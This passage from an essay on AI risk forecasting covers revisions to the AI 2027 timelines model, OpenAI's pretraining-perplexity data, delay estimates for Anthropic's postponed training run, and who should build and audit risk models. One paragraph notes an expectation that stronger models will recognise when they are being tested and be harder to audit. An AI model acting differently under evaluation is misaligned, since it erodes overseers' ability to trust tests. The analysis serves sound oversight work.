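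Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication. He agreed to drop one argument for the faster curve and to correct parts of the write-up, and he had already released a version that gave the 10 percent a range. The forecasters still considered their model the least bad one available and thought publishing it let other people find its mistakes. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That is a fair point when a forecast expects the trend to change. But if past data can't support the shape of a curve, the forecaster needs another strong argument for it, and the original write-up didn't have one.

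### The replacement

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old timelines model. With median values for every parameter, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The authors divided the five years among their changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| A smaller boost from AI doing AI research | 2 years |
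| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model predicted. Most of the rest came from rethinking how AI research works. For instance, the old model inadvertently assumed that software improvements never get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help researchers before it could replace them. Both problems could have been found without new evidence.

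By Lakatos's standard, the revision does fairly well, because it moved the headline date by five years instead of protecting the old conclusion. Kokotajlo also named evidence that would change his mind. He would expect automation sooner if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if it only doubled. But he still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two late, and a scenario is very hard to refute if its date can keep moving.

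The new model also kept the feature that titotal had criticised most. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with eight in the simpler alternative. The one that controls whether doublings get easier could by itself move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Users can at least see this on the model's website and choose steady doubling instead. With Kokotajlo's other settings, that puts the date in 2034, five years later than his original result.

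Three months after the replacement came out, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again and tentatively planned to update them every quarter. Kokotajlo's revenue test has since supported the shift to earlier dates. The group had put the leading AI companies' yearly revenue at about $20 billion in late 2025, and by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion in July 2026. Kokotajlo had also thought it more likely than not that benchmark progress would slow within a year or two, but it has not slowed so far in 2026.

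### OpenAI's pretraining data

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, contains evidence that bears on all such forecasts. It reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

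In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

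How a risk model should change depends on why the rate changed. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI's own contribution. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the rate should drop once the company has caught up, whereas it should hold or rise if AI is now driving the research. The next few AI models will help show which explanation is right, so a modeller who prefers one should commit to a prediction now.

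Pretraining also accounts for only part of AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored much the same, though they were almost three years apart. AI improved enormously in those years, mainly because of reasoning and other training after pretraining. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note from 5 December about two broader capability indices that don't show the same break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

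For the release model, the data most directly undermine the assumption that AI will improve at last year's pace. They also reduce confidence in the tests, because OpenAI expects models with lower perplexity to recognise more often when they are being tested and to be harder to audit. They don't directly affect the estimates of how many criminals want to attack a power grid or how well the company isolates its computers. A modeller who doubled every number because "AI is speeding up" would be changing those estimates without direct evidence.

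### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The next day, Lifland published estimates, based on the AI Futures Project's modelling, of how long this and other measures would delay dangerous capabilities.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
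| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days before doing so | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. It is probably small because Anthropic's other research continues, and in most of the group's simulations the majority of progress comes from better software. The figures for the waiting periods assume that companies observe those periods throughout the rapid progress.

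The model may be adequate for ranking these measures even if its dates are wrong by years, since a rule that applies to every new AI model should delay progress more than a single postponement. It can't show how much the postponement reduces risk, because it leaves out the security and alignment work that Anthropic wanted the time for. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 percent a month, to use invented numbers, a three-day delay would put off about 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the extra work cut a 1.5 percent yearly risk of theft by a tenth, it would remove 0.15 points, which is more than the delay puts off. The board would need a different model to estimate the benefit of that work.

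### Revising the release model

Suppose new evidence doubles the probability of each scenario in the original release model, to 3, 2 and 1 percent. The total rises from about 3 percent to 5.9 percent, which is over the board's 5 percent limit, so the board can no longer release the system to the public. Increasing all three probabilities by about 70 percent would have been enough to exceed the limit.

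The record of assumptions helps the board check whether all three probabilities should double. If a lack of laboratory skill is still the main obstacle to a biological weapon, faster progress in software may leave the biological risk at 1 percent. Doubling only the other two gives a total of 4.9 percent, just under the 5 percent limit. The board may also doubt that the acceleration will last. If the risk is 5.9 percent when it lasts and 3 percent when it doesn't, the average passes the limit once the board is about 70 percent sure that it will last.

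The modellers might respond that they had forgotten to include the company's monitoring, which would bring the total back down to about 3.5 percent. They could be right. The board could apply Lakatos's test by asking them for a prediction, such as that the monitors will stop at least half of a set of staged attacks, and having it checked before release. Without such a prediction, the board has only a convenient correction made just after the total crossed the limit.

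Even valid corrections can mislead if modellers look for them only when they dislike the result. A team that searches for forgotten defences only when the total seems too high will produce estimates that drift downwards. The board can ask the modellers to search for missing routes whenever they search for missing defences.

### Who revises and who checks

Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought developers should build at least the first version of a risk model, since they know the most about their own systems. Outside evaluators would then test it, challenge it or extend it with their own information. An organisation that helps a developer build its model shouldn't also audit it. Jackson and colleagues suggest research into assigning auditors at random, which would stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

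Outsiders need access to do this. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting independent evaluators and OpenAI said it would do the same. Without independent evaluators, even simple claims are hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its postponed training run or will see the new one. The writer still believes the company moved something, because it also mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

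Publishing a model in full would create a different danger, since a detailed model of an attack shows an attacker which steps matter most. Workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. They thought a model's structure would often be more useful to others than its parameter values, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. Withholding details restricts public scrutiny. For example, titotal needed both the code and the numbers to find the faults in the AI 2027 model. A reviewer with clearance would have to do that checking for a model of a biological attack. Participants also suggested legal protection for organisations that disclose a danger before anyone has a defence against it, because fear of liability gives them a reason to keep quiet.

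The strongest objection to letting developers go first is that they gain from low estimates. A company that finds a risk above the limit loses sales to rivals that find a lower risk. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Independent review changes little if the developer can ignore it. Lifland wants governments to be able to block a release, though he expects judgments to be disputed because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

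An international body might combine models from several teams, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. Workshop participants liked the idea but noted that the panel works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. An AI panel would also face such pressure from companies.

A regulator could reduce the bias by letting a developer raise its estimate at any time but requiring an independent reviewer's agreement to lower it. A developer that expects trouble lowering its estimate again may be slower to raise it, so the reviewer would also need the power to start a revision whenever a recorded assumption fails.
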